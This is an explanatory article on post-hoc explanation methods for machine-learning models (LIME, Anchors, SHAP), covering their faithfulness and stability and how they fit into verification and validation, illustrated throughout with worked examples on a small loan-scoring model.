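# Post-hoc explanation of machine-learning models (LIME, SHAP and related methods) and its place in lifecycle verification and validation

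## Post-hoc explanation, verification and validation in outline

Post-hoc explanation methods produce an account of a machine-learning model's predictions after the model has been trained. The account is usually a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its features using a rule from game theory. Engineers check systems through the older practices of verification and validation, and they repeat these checks over a system's life. Researchers disagree about whether explanations belong among these checks and how far engineers can rely on them there.

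### Accuracy without understanding

Developers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as a measure of predictive performance that does not consider how or why the model makes a prediction. A model can therefore be very accurate and still be a black box, meaning that nobody, including its developers, can follow its computation.

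In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or if its owner keeps it secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It takes more than 130 factors as input. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as dependent on the audience, so a model may be clear to its developers but opaque to a domain expert or a customer.

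A very small model makes these ideas concrete. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: a steady job (x1), low debt (x2) and membership of a certain postcode group (x3). The score is

0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.2·x1·x2

and the bank approves the loan at 0.45 or more. Postcode does not enter the formula, so four rows cover all eight possible applicants.

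| Steady job (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 | decline |
| no | yes | 0.3 | decline |
| yes | no | 0.5 | approve |
| yes | yes | 0.8 | approve |

An applicant with all three features scores 0.8. The last term of the formula is an interaction, which adds 0.2 only when an applicant has both a steady job and low debt. Low debt therefore raises the score by 0.1 for someone without a steady job and by 0.3 for someone with one. The score depends on both of these features, but the approval threshold is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the decision depends only on the job.

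Anyone who can read the formula can follow this model. If the bank hides the formula and shows outsiders only applications and scores, the same model becomes a black box of the secret kind. It is a useful example because we can check any explanation of it against the formula, which is harder to do with a large network.

### Explaining a black box, or doing without one

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow its computation directly. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models because their own structure explains them, and that explanation is faithful to what they compute. Post-hoc methods add a separate explanation, often a surrogate model that imitates the original. She reasons that a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would be the original, so any useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the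 black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a surrogate can match a model's predictions without using the same features. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the original model never uses. In the loan example, suppose everyone in the bank's records with a steady job lived in the same postcode group and everyone else lived outside it. The rule "approve that postcode group" would match every decision on file but give a false account of how the model computed them.

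Rudin's argument from imperfect agreement applies most strongly to surrogates. A feature attribution can be partial and still correct, as when it assigns postcode a contribution of zero. Rudin separately objects that such partial accounts often leave out too much to be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Researchers had made this claim about language models because of their attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each word, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

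Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model over all its inputs, for instance by showing that a steady job separates approvals from refusals. A local explanation describes one case, for instance by showing that the applicant who scores 0.8 would score 0.3 lower without low-debt status. If half of all applicants had steady jobs, low debt would raise the score by 0.2 on average, although the effect would differ from 0.2 for every applicant.

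### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. A loan officer would probably accept "approved because of low debt" for the applicant who scores 0.8, but without low debt the score would be 0.5 and the bank would still approve the loan. The explanation is reasonable as a partial account of the score but false as an account of the decision, so anyone judging faithfulness first has to decide which output is being explained.

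Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it. They conclude that human opinion has no place in a test of faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

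Evidence that people work better with the explanations also does not show that the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give a contrived counterexample, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it because they could use the kind of highlight to identify correct answers, even though the choice of word or mark would be arbitrary.

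They also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and a determined critic will therefore always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They share Rudin's premise that explanations must be wrong somewhere, but not her conclusion that this makes explanations untrustworthy.

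### Origins in 2016

Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and a trace of the steps could be the basis for an explanation. The abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, dates from a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It became popular after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it.

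DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The call attributes opacity partly to AI's success, since the learned models that displaced symbolic systems were more effective and harder to explain. It outlines three strategies: modifying deep networks to learn more explainable features, developing interpretable models, and experimenting on any model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable one. DARPA called the last strategy model induction and gave LIME as an example. Afroogh and colleagues list LIME among the techniques the programme funded, but the call already cites it as existing work.

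Research in DARPA's explainable AI programme started in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which reports this, Gunning and Aha held that an explanation's effectiveness must be judged by how it helps users, and planned experiments on satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. These measures are sensible for a programme aimed at end users, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they do not test faithfulness. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the programme's output as largely concerned with local and post-hoc explanation of deep learning, although the call had also included interpretable models.

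The call's assumption of an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability has drawn particular criticism. DARPA illustrated the tension with a chart that placed deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data, and Gunning and Aha themselves call it notional. Rudin reports that when she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set, while being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and make better predictions. Her case is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, which lenders have. She concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

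The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year. Afroogh and colleagues interpret it as containing a "right to explanation" that made XAI a matter of compliance. However, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that such rights, as data-protection law typically frames them, do not require the explanation to be faithful.

### Verification, validation and the lifecycle

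Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation confirms that the system meets its users' requirements for a specific intended use. SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, summarises verification as showing that the system was built right (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as showing that "The right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

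Suppose the bank's specification consists of the scoring formula, the threshold of 0.45 and a rule that postcode must have no influence. To verify the model, an engineer can run all eight possible applicants through it and compare the results with the specification. To validate it, the bank must check whether the people it approves repay their loans and whether it rejects people the bank would want. A pensioner with a secure income and no job can score 0.3 at most. The model could pass all eight tests and still wrongly reject that applicant, because whoever wrote the specification forgot about pensions. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* makes the general point that a system can pass every formal verification check and still disappoint its users if the requirements did not capture their needs.

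The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "evaluation" as the broad term. In it, verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one of many methods for carrying them out. Validation requires knowledge of a model's use and context, which its developer often lacks. Other fields use the words differently. Banks call the independent review of a model "validation". Afroogh and colleagues use "verification" for experts checking predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, much of which an engineer would call validation.

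The lifecycle is the sequence of stages from a system's conception to its retirement. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* divides it into design, data, training, evaluation, integration, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. The ISO/IEC standard *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) adapts existing systems and software standards to AI. A vendor's summary of the same title, from iTeh Standards, lists continuous validation among the processes specific to AI.

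Checks begin before there is a model to run. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* includes among its tasks validating the assumptions behind a system's design and data collection. NIST's *Audience* (2023), part of its risk-management framework for AI, recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it.

The checks have to be repeated because their results go out of date. NIST calls evaluation results time-bound, and considers this limitation especially marked in AI because a system's surroundings can change and some systems keep learning after release. In a recession, for example, a steady job might become a poorer guide to repayment. The loan model would still match its specification, but last year's validation would no longer hold. Official guidance is unfinished, and NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)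 in August as an initial public draft, with comments open until 6 October.

### Three kinds of checking

People who bring explanations into verification and validation may be checking the explanation itself or using it to check the model. Much checking of models involves no explanation.

Checking an explanation means testing whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose an attribution method credits postcode with part of the applicant's 0.8. The tester changes the postcode, holds everything else fixed and gets 0.8 again. The fault is in the explanation, not the model. Repeating the method would not have exposed the error, because a method can credit postcode on every run. *XAI-Refine* (2026), which concerns models that predict brain age, notes that a finding that recurs across training runs may still misdescribe the predictor. Its system therefore adds further tests, such as controlled changes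 to inputs and comparisons with randomised models. Faithfulness tests are proxies that rest on differing assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

When a reviewer uses an explanation to check the model, the same number has a different meaning. If the bank retrains its model and the new version gives weight to postcode, a faithful attribution for postcode will be non-zero, and the reviewer will have caught a breach of the specification. But a non-zero figure could come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation, and the reviewer cannot tell which without first checking the explanation. A false zero is worse because it gives the reviewer no reason to investigate further.

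*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes this use of explanations at every stage for Britain's health service. Local explanations would show during validation whether predictions align with clinical reasoning, and both local and global explanations would inform monitoring after release. But alignment with clinical reasoning is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. If the explanations are unfaithful, clinicians could approve reasoning that the model never followed.

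*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further. It concludes that nobody can deduce anything tangible about a model from current local explanations unless the model's developer also asserts that the decision function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable (changes little for similar inputs). The paper therefore questions whether such explanations suit auditing or regulation in their present form, but leaves open whether versions with added information might. In the loan model, for example, an auditor who learns that low debt contributed 0.3 for one applicant still doesn't know what it would contribute for the next, who may have no job.

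Checking a model without explanation means comparing its behaviour directly with a requirement. For example, running the loan model on all eight possible applicants would reveal any influence of postcode without attributions. For larger models, *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), a paper on mobile-network software, lists criteria such as resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has altered to cause an error) and tolerance of missing features. Engineers can sometimes determine whether a model meets such criteria across a whole range of inputs by using mixed-integer programming or logic-based solvers, but these tools scale poorly. The number of possible applicants grows from eight with three yes/no features to more than a billion with thirty. NIST considers formal verification of large models not generally achievable, so evaluators have to rely on samples and estimates of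 likelihood.

Direct checking and explanation overlap in places. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* describes the two as closely linked, with robustness results informing explanations and the other way round. In the loan model, an engineer who runs all four applicants with steady jobs and finds that the bank approves every one has also proved that a steady job alone is enough to explain an approval.

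## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based it on the idea that a model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave fairly simply close to a single input. LIME fits a linear surrogate model to the black box near that input and uses the surrogate's weights as the feature attribution. It needs only the black box's outputs, so it works on any model. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) still counts LIME among five widely used explanation methods.

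### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into components that a person would recognise and that the software can switch on or off. In text, a component is a word, and switching it off removes it. In an image, a component is a superpixel (a patch of adjoining, similar pixels), and switching it off paints the patch grey. The components need not be the features that the model uses. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

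Tables need different treatment because a value such as an applicant's income can't be deleted. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the standard software divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. A component is then the range that contains the original applicant's value, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000". It is on for any applicant whose income falls in that range and off for everyone else.

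LIME then generates perturbed versions of the input. For text and images, it randomly picks how many components to keep, and then which ones. For tables, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. Because it draws each feature separately, it ignores correlations between features, so some of the resulting applicants could not exist.

LIME then runs the black box on every version and records its outputs, which takes most of the time. With 5,000 versions, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

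Versions close to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight from an exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is a perturbed version and D(x, z) is the distance between them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as distance increases. An unchanged version has a weight of 1, and a distant one has a weight near 0 if σ is small.

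Finally, LIME chooses the surrogate that solves

minimise L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) over all g in G, where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, f is the black box and f(z) is its output for version z, such as the probability of one class. The list z′ represents version z with a one or zero for each component. G is the family of permitted surrogates, here linear models, and g is one of them. L adds up the squared differences between surrogate and black box over all versions, each multiplied by that version's weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, which keeps the explanation short. Searching directly for the best K components would take too long, so they select them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights of the selected components by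 least squares.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### The loan model

The applicant who scores 0.8 has a steady job, low debt and the postcode. Three components have only eight on/off patterns, so LIME can use all eight instead of a random sample. If there is also no penalty and D² is the number of components switched off, each one switched off multiplies a version's weight by r = exp(−1/σ²).

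| Steady job | Low debt | Postcode | Score | Weight | Surrogate at r = 1 | Surrogate at r = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.792 |
| on | on | off | 0.8 | r | 0.75 | 0.792 |
| on | off | on | 0.5 | r | 0.55 | 0.532 |
| on | off | off | 0.5 | r² | 0.55 | 0.532 |
| off | on | on | 0.3 | r | 0.35 | 0.332 |
| off | on | off | 0.3 | r² | 0.35 | 0.332 |
| off | off | on | 0.2 | r² | 0.15 | 0.072 |
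| off | off | off | 0.2 | r³ | 0.15 | 0.072 |

A linear surrogate has no interaction term, so it has to share out the model's 0.2·x1·x2 between the two features. Let p = 1/(1 + r), which is the share of the total weight belonging to versions with a given component on. The product x1·x2 equals p·x1 + p·x2 − p² + (x1 − p)(x2 − p). The last part has a weighted average of zero whether x1 is on or off, and the same is true for x2, so a linear fit cannot capture any of it. That leaves the surrogate

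(0.2 − 0.2p²) + (0.3 + 0.2p)·x1 + (0.1 + 0.2p)·x2

At r = 1, where all versions count equally, p is 1/2, and LIME gives the job 0.40 and low debt 0.20. At r = 1/4, p is 0.8 and the figures are 0.46 and 0.26. Postcode correctly gets zero in both cases.

Both results are correct for their settings. With equal sample weights, LIME reports a feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features. As r shrinks towards zero, the feature weights approach 0.5 and 0.3, the amounts this applicant would lose by giving up the job or the low debt. The user's choice of kernel width therefore determines what LIME measures, and a reader cannot identify that choice from the feature weights alone.

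Many users will keep LIME's default, which makes the explanation much less local than the method's name suggests. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg report a default that amounts to σ² = 1.5d, where d is the number of features. In the loan model, this makes r about 0.80 and the weights 0.41 and 0.21, close to the equal-weight answer. By the same formula, a version with every component switched off still has a weight of about 0.51, regardless of the number of features.

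### What LIME converges to

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, the weights from the table version converge to fixed values, and they derive a formula for them. When the kernel is wide, a feature's weight is the average output over versions where the feature stays in its original bin, minus the average over versions where it does not. The loan model scores 0.65 on average with a job and 0.25 without one, and the difference is the 0.40 above.

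The formula implies that a feature the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, each weight is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the model is smooth, LIME's weights resemble the sum over each superpixel of integrated gradients, which are calculated from the model's slopes.

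However, the proportionality can hide important features. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features, for an input near the middle of the data. With four bins per feature, LIME produced clear weights. With five, all ten weights fell close to zero, although the model depended on the features as much as before. An odd number of bins puts the input in the central bin, and the values in the bins on either side average to roughly the value in the middle. More samples would not have helped, because the weights were converging to zero.

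Kernel width can distort explanations in a similar way. In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of a slightly simplified LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used a model that computes 10·x1 − 10·x2. Reducing their width parameter from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. Their later work shows that width alone cannot do this to a linear model in the default software. But for a non-linear model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of one feature's weight, so a user could see the same feature as evidence for or against the prediction. They therefore recommend wide kernels, although these make the explanation less local.

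LIME can also give a feature a large weight where the model is flat. One experiment used a tree trained on a function with a single bump. At inputs far from the bump, LIME still gave one feature a large weight, because those inputs were in the same bin as the bump along that feature. The default kernel depends on how many features fall in different bins, not on how far apart the points are. Such alignments are rarer when there are many features.

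Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were simple enough to inspect and used at most ten words for any one prediction. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that it can find the words such models use, but recall does not measure whether the weights have the right size or sign. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model bends sharply near the input, and proposed showing users an estimate of the surrogate's error. In the loan example at r = 1, this estimate would show that the surrogate gives the applicant 0.75 instead of 0.8.

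### Different answers on a rerun

Most inputs have too many on/off patterns for LIME to try them all, so it draws a random sample, which differs from run to run. Without postcode, for example, there are four combinations of job and debt, and a run might draw only three. If it misses the combination of a job and high debt, the fitted weights are 0.5 for the job and 0.1 for low debt. If it misses the combination of no job and low debt, both weights are 0.3. The job is five times as important as low debt in one explanation and equally important in the other, although the applicant and the model have not changed.

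Drawing more samples reduces this variation. *GLIME* (2023) gives a sample size that guarantees LIME's weights will be close to the values they converge to. That sample size grows more than sixteenfold with every added component, though LIME may often need far fewer samples. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable, but only because the software then draws the same sample each time.

A recent measurement on images suggests that reruns of LIME can agree fairly well. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, keeping the superpixels fixed and changing only the random versions of each image. It scored how well the ten runs agreed on the ranking of the top ten superpixels, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME scored 0.889. Two variants that fill the hidden patches with realistic image content instead of grey scored lower, at 0.852 and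 0.723.

### Different answers for nearly identical inputs

Even with unlimited samples, two nearly identical inputs can receive quite different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched near each test input for the neighbour whose explanation differed most relative to its distance from that input. LIME and SHAP were both stable on a linear classifier with two features, but on a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbours. In a test on handwritten digits, adding slight noise barely changed the network's predicted probability but greatly changed LIME's explanations. In the worst cases, LIME was the most affected of the methods compared.

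Part of this effect may be variation between runs, since LIME draws a new sample for each input and the measure divides by a very small distance. But Garreau and von Luxburg also identify a cause unrelated to sampling. In LIME's version for tabular data, all inputs that share the same bins get the same explanation, and the explanation can jump when one value crosses a bin's edge. Two applicants whose incomes differ by one euro could therefore receive different explanations, even though a difference of several thousand euros within a bin could leave the explanation unchanged.

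Some variation between neighbours' explanations is correct, because the model itself behaves differently for them. In the loan model at r = 1/4, low debt gets 0.26 for the applicant with a job but would get only 0.14 for an applicant with low debt and no job. Smoothing out that difference would hide the interaction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model may want to see every quirk that affects its output. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs explanations at least as steady as the model, and perhaps steadier.

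The stability of LIME's explanations also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored this stability for four tree-based models on German Credit, a standard lending dataset. The score was 0.791 for a random forest but only 0.636 for LightGBM, which builds its trees in sequence. A bank that changed its model could therefore make its explanations less stable without changing LIME.

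### Stabilised variants

Researchers have proposed many versions of LIME to address these problems. *ABLE* (2025) requires a stable explanation to change little with either a new random seed or slight noise in the input. It lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME as variants that improve the sampling. Better sampling makes reruns more consistent, but it does not remove jumps caused by the bins.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The multiple is the model's steepest slope divided by twice the spread of the perturbations, and it does not grow with the number of features. Doubling the spread halves the bound, but the explanation then describes a wider region, the same trade-off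 as with kernel width.

Other variants replace the linear surrogate. HF-LIME samples from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of joined straight pieces, so its slope can change from one piece to the next. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), it had significantly lower error than LIME and another variant, LEMON, on every dataset and classifier tested. Its errors also varied less, but this alone doesn't show that a rerun would return the same explanation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees, which can represent interactions. A tree that split first on the job and then on debt would reproduce all four loan scores exactly. The reader would have to follow branches instead of comparing a few weights, which is manageable with two features but gets harder as the tree grows.

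Stability also does not guarantee faithfulness. In Garreau and von Luxburg's five-bin example, reruns would agree on weights near zero for features that the model uses. A less stable method can also be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply correct attributions for comparison. LIME was the least robust of the three but the most accurate.

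### Anchors

LIME doesn't specify which other inputs its weights apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, tried to fix this in *Anchors* (2018) with a method that produces rules. Each rule, called an anchor, is a condition that is locally "sufficient" for a prediction, so changing the rest of the input will rarely alter the result. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none.

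Two quantities describe a rule A for an input x:

Precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

Coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A

Here z is a randomly perturbed input and f(x) is the model's decision. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method should return the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability. The text version has a default threshold of 0.95, according to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022).

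For the loan applicant, suppose that all eight combinations of features are equally likely and that the decision to explain is "approve".

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| postcode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| steady job | 1 | 0.5 |
| steady job and low debt | 1 | 0.25 |

Anchors would choose the rule "steady job", because adding low debt would halve the coverage without improving precision. LIME gave low debt a weight of 0.20 or more, but the results are consistent because LIME was explaining the score and Anchors the decision. If LIME were applied to the decision (1 for approve, 0 for decline), it would give the job a weight of 1 and low debt a weight of 0.

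With a real model, the software has to estimate precision from samples, and there are too many possible rules to test each one thoroughly. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes the default version for text, which uses the KL-LUCB algorithm to concentrate samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart and then picks the shortest rule that qualifies. Shorter rules tend to have larger coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a precursor of Anchors, also looked for the shortest rule, partly because short rules are easier to read.

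Precision depends on where the perturbed inputs come from. If job and postcode always coincided in the bank's records, as in the earlier example, a sample drawn from those records would give "postcode" a precision of 1. Drawing each feature independently lowers the precision back to 0.5, but only because the sample then includes applicants unlike anyone in the records.

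## How SHAP divides a prediction among its features

LIME's surrogate may not match the prediction it explains. For example, it gave 0.75 for the loan applicant whom the model scores at 0.8. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that divides the difference between the prediction and a starting value among the features, so its attributions always add up to that difference. The rule uses a value function, which specifies the model's prediction when only some of the features are known. There are several ways to define that prediction, and they can give different attributions for the same model and applicant.

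### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the joint earnings of a group of players. The value function v states how much each subset S of the players could earn without the others. When the rule explains a model, the players are features, and v(S) is the prediction based on the features in S alone. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

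The sum covers every subset S that leaves out feature i. The total number of features is n, the number in S is |S|, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

The formula averages the change in the prediction when feature i is revealed, over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The features in S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The fraction in the formula is therefore the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

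Suppose that any feature not yet revealed for the loan applicant takes the value zero, meaning no job, high debt and a different postcode. With nothing revealed, the score is 0.2. Revealing the job before the debt raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. Revealing it after the debt raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. Each case covers half of the possible orders, so the job's attribution is the average of the two gains, 0.4. Low debt adds 0.1 if it comes before the job and 0.3 if it comes after, so its attribution is 0.2. Postcode never changes the score, so its attribution is 0. The three attributions add up to 0.6, the difference between the score with nothing revealed (0.2) and the score with everything revealed (0.8).

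LIME also gave 0.40, 0.20 and 0 when all versions counted equally. The two methods agree here because no interaction involves more than two features. If a model multiplied three yes/no features together, then for an input with all three, the Shapley formula would give each feature 1/3, while LIME would give each 1/4.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
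- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal attributions.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

All four concern the value function v, which is different from the model f. Much of the later criticism of SHAP depends on this distinction.

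### What Lundberg and Lee added

Statisticians were already using Shapley values to measure feature importance in linear regression in the 1980s, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied them to single predictions before SHAP appeared. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this work to other explanation methods. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the form

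g(z′) = φ_0 + φ_1·z′_1 + … + φ_M·z′_M

where z′_i is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is missing, and M is the number of features. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties within this family. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the model's prediction. Missingness gives zero to features that are absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME chooses its kernel by rule of thumb and so can violate local accuracy or consistency.

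*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small models of disease risk to show why consistency matters. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 for a cough. An older method, Saabas, follows the patient's path down the decision tree and credits each feature with the change in average risk at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas gives cough 40 in model A but only 25 in model B, because model B's tree splits on cough first. The Shapley value for cough rises with the model's reliance on it, from 30 in model A to 35 in model B. When the researchers showed model A's tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the credit, the most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is evidence that people find the division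 plausible, but it doesn't show that the division is faithful to the model.

The uniqueness proof has a gap. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant because their other three properties implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), using a method that always reveals the features in one fixed order. For a product of three features, this method gives almost all the credit to the last one, yet it satisfies all three properties. Adding symmetry back repairs the theorem. They also criticise Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, because it works layer by layer. A network that computes (x1·x2)·x3 can therefore get different attributions from one that computes x1·(x2·x3), although their outputs are identical.

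### The value function decides the answer

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in the whole method. There are three common choices for an input x:

- **Baseline:** v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values from a fixed reference input.
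- **Marginal:** v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others come from records in the data, whether or not those records resemble x.
- **Conditional:** v(S) is the average output over the records that match x on the features in S.

Many papers call marginal averages "interventional" and conditional averages "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their software approximated these by assuming the features were independent, which gives marginal averages.

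Consider the applicant who scores 0.8, and suppose that half of the bank's past applicants had steady jobs, half had low debt, and the two were independent. The average score is then 0.45, which happens to equal the approval threshold. The last column below also assumes that postcode matches job in every record, and its calculation infers missing features from known ones.

| Known features | All-zero baseline | Average data (marginal) | Postcode matches job (conditional) |
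|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| job | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| debt | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| postcode | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| job, debt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| job, postcode | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| debt, postcode | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| all three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With average data, revealing the job first raises the prediction by 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, and revealing it after the debt raises it by 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The job's attribution is the average of these two increases, 0.225. For low debt the increases are 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.125. Postcode gets 0. The three attributions add up to 0.35, the difference between the applicant's prediction of 0.8 and the average of 0.45.

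In the conditional case, learning the postcode reveals whether the applicant has a job. Whichever of the two features comes second therefore adds nothing.

| Order of revealing | Job | Low debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, debt, postcode | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| job, postcode, debt | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| debt, job, postcode | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| debt, postcode, job | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| postcode, job, debt | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
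| postcode, debt, job | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.108** | **0.133** | **0.108** |

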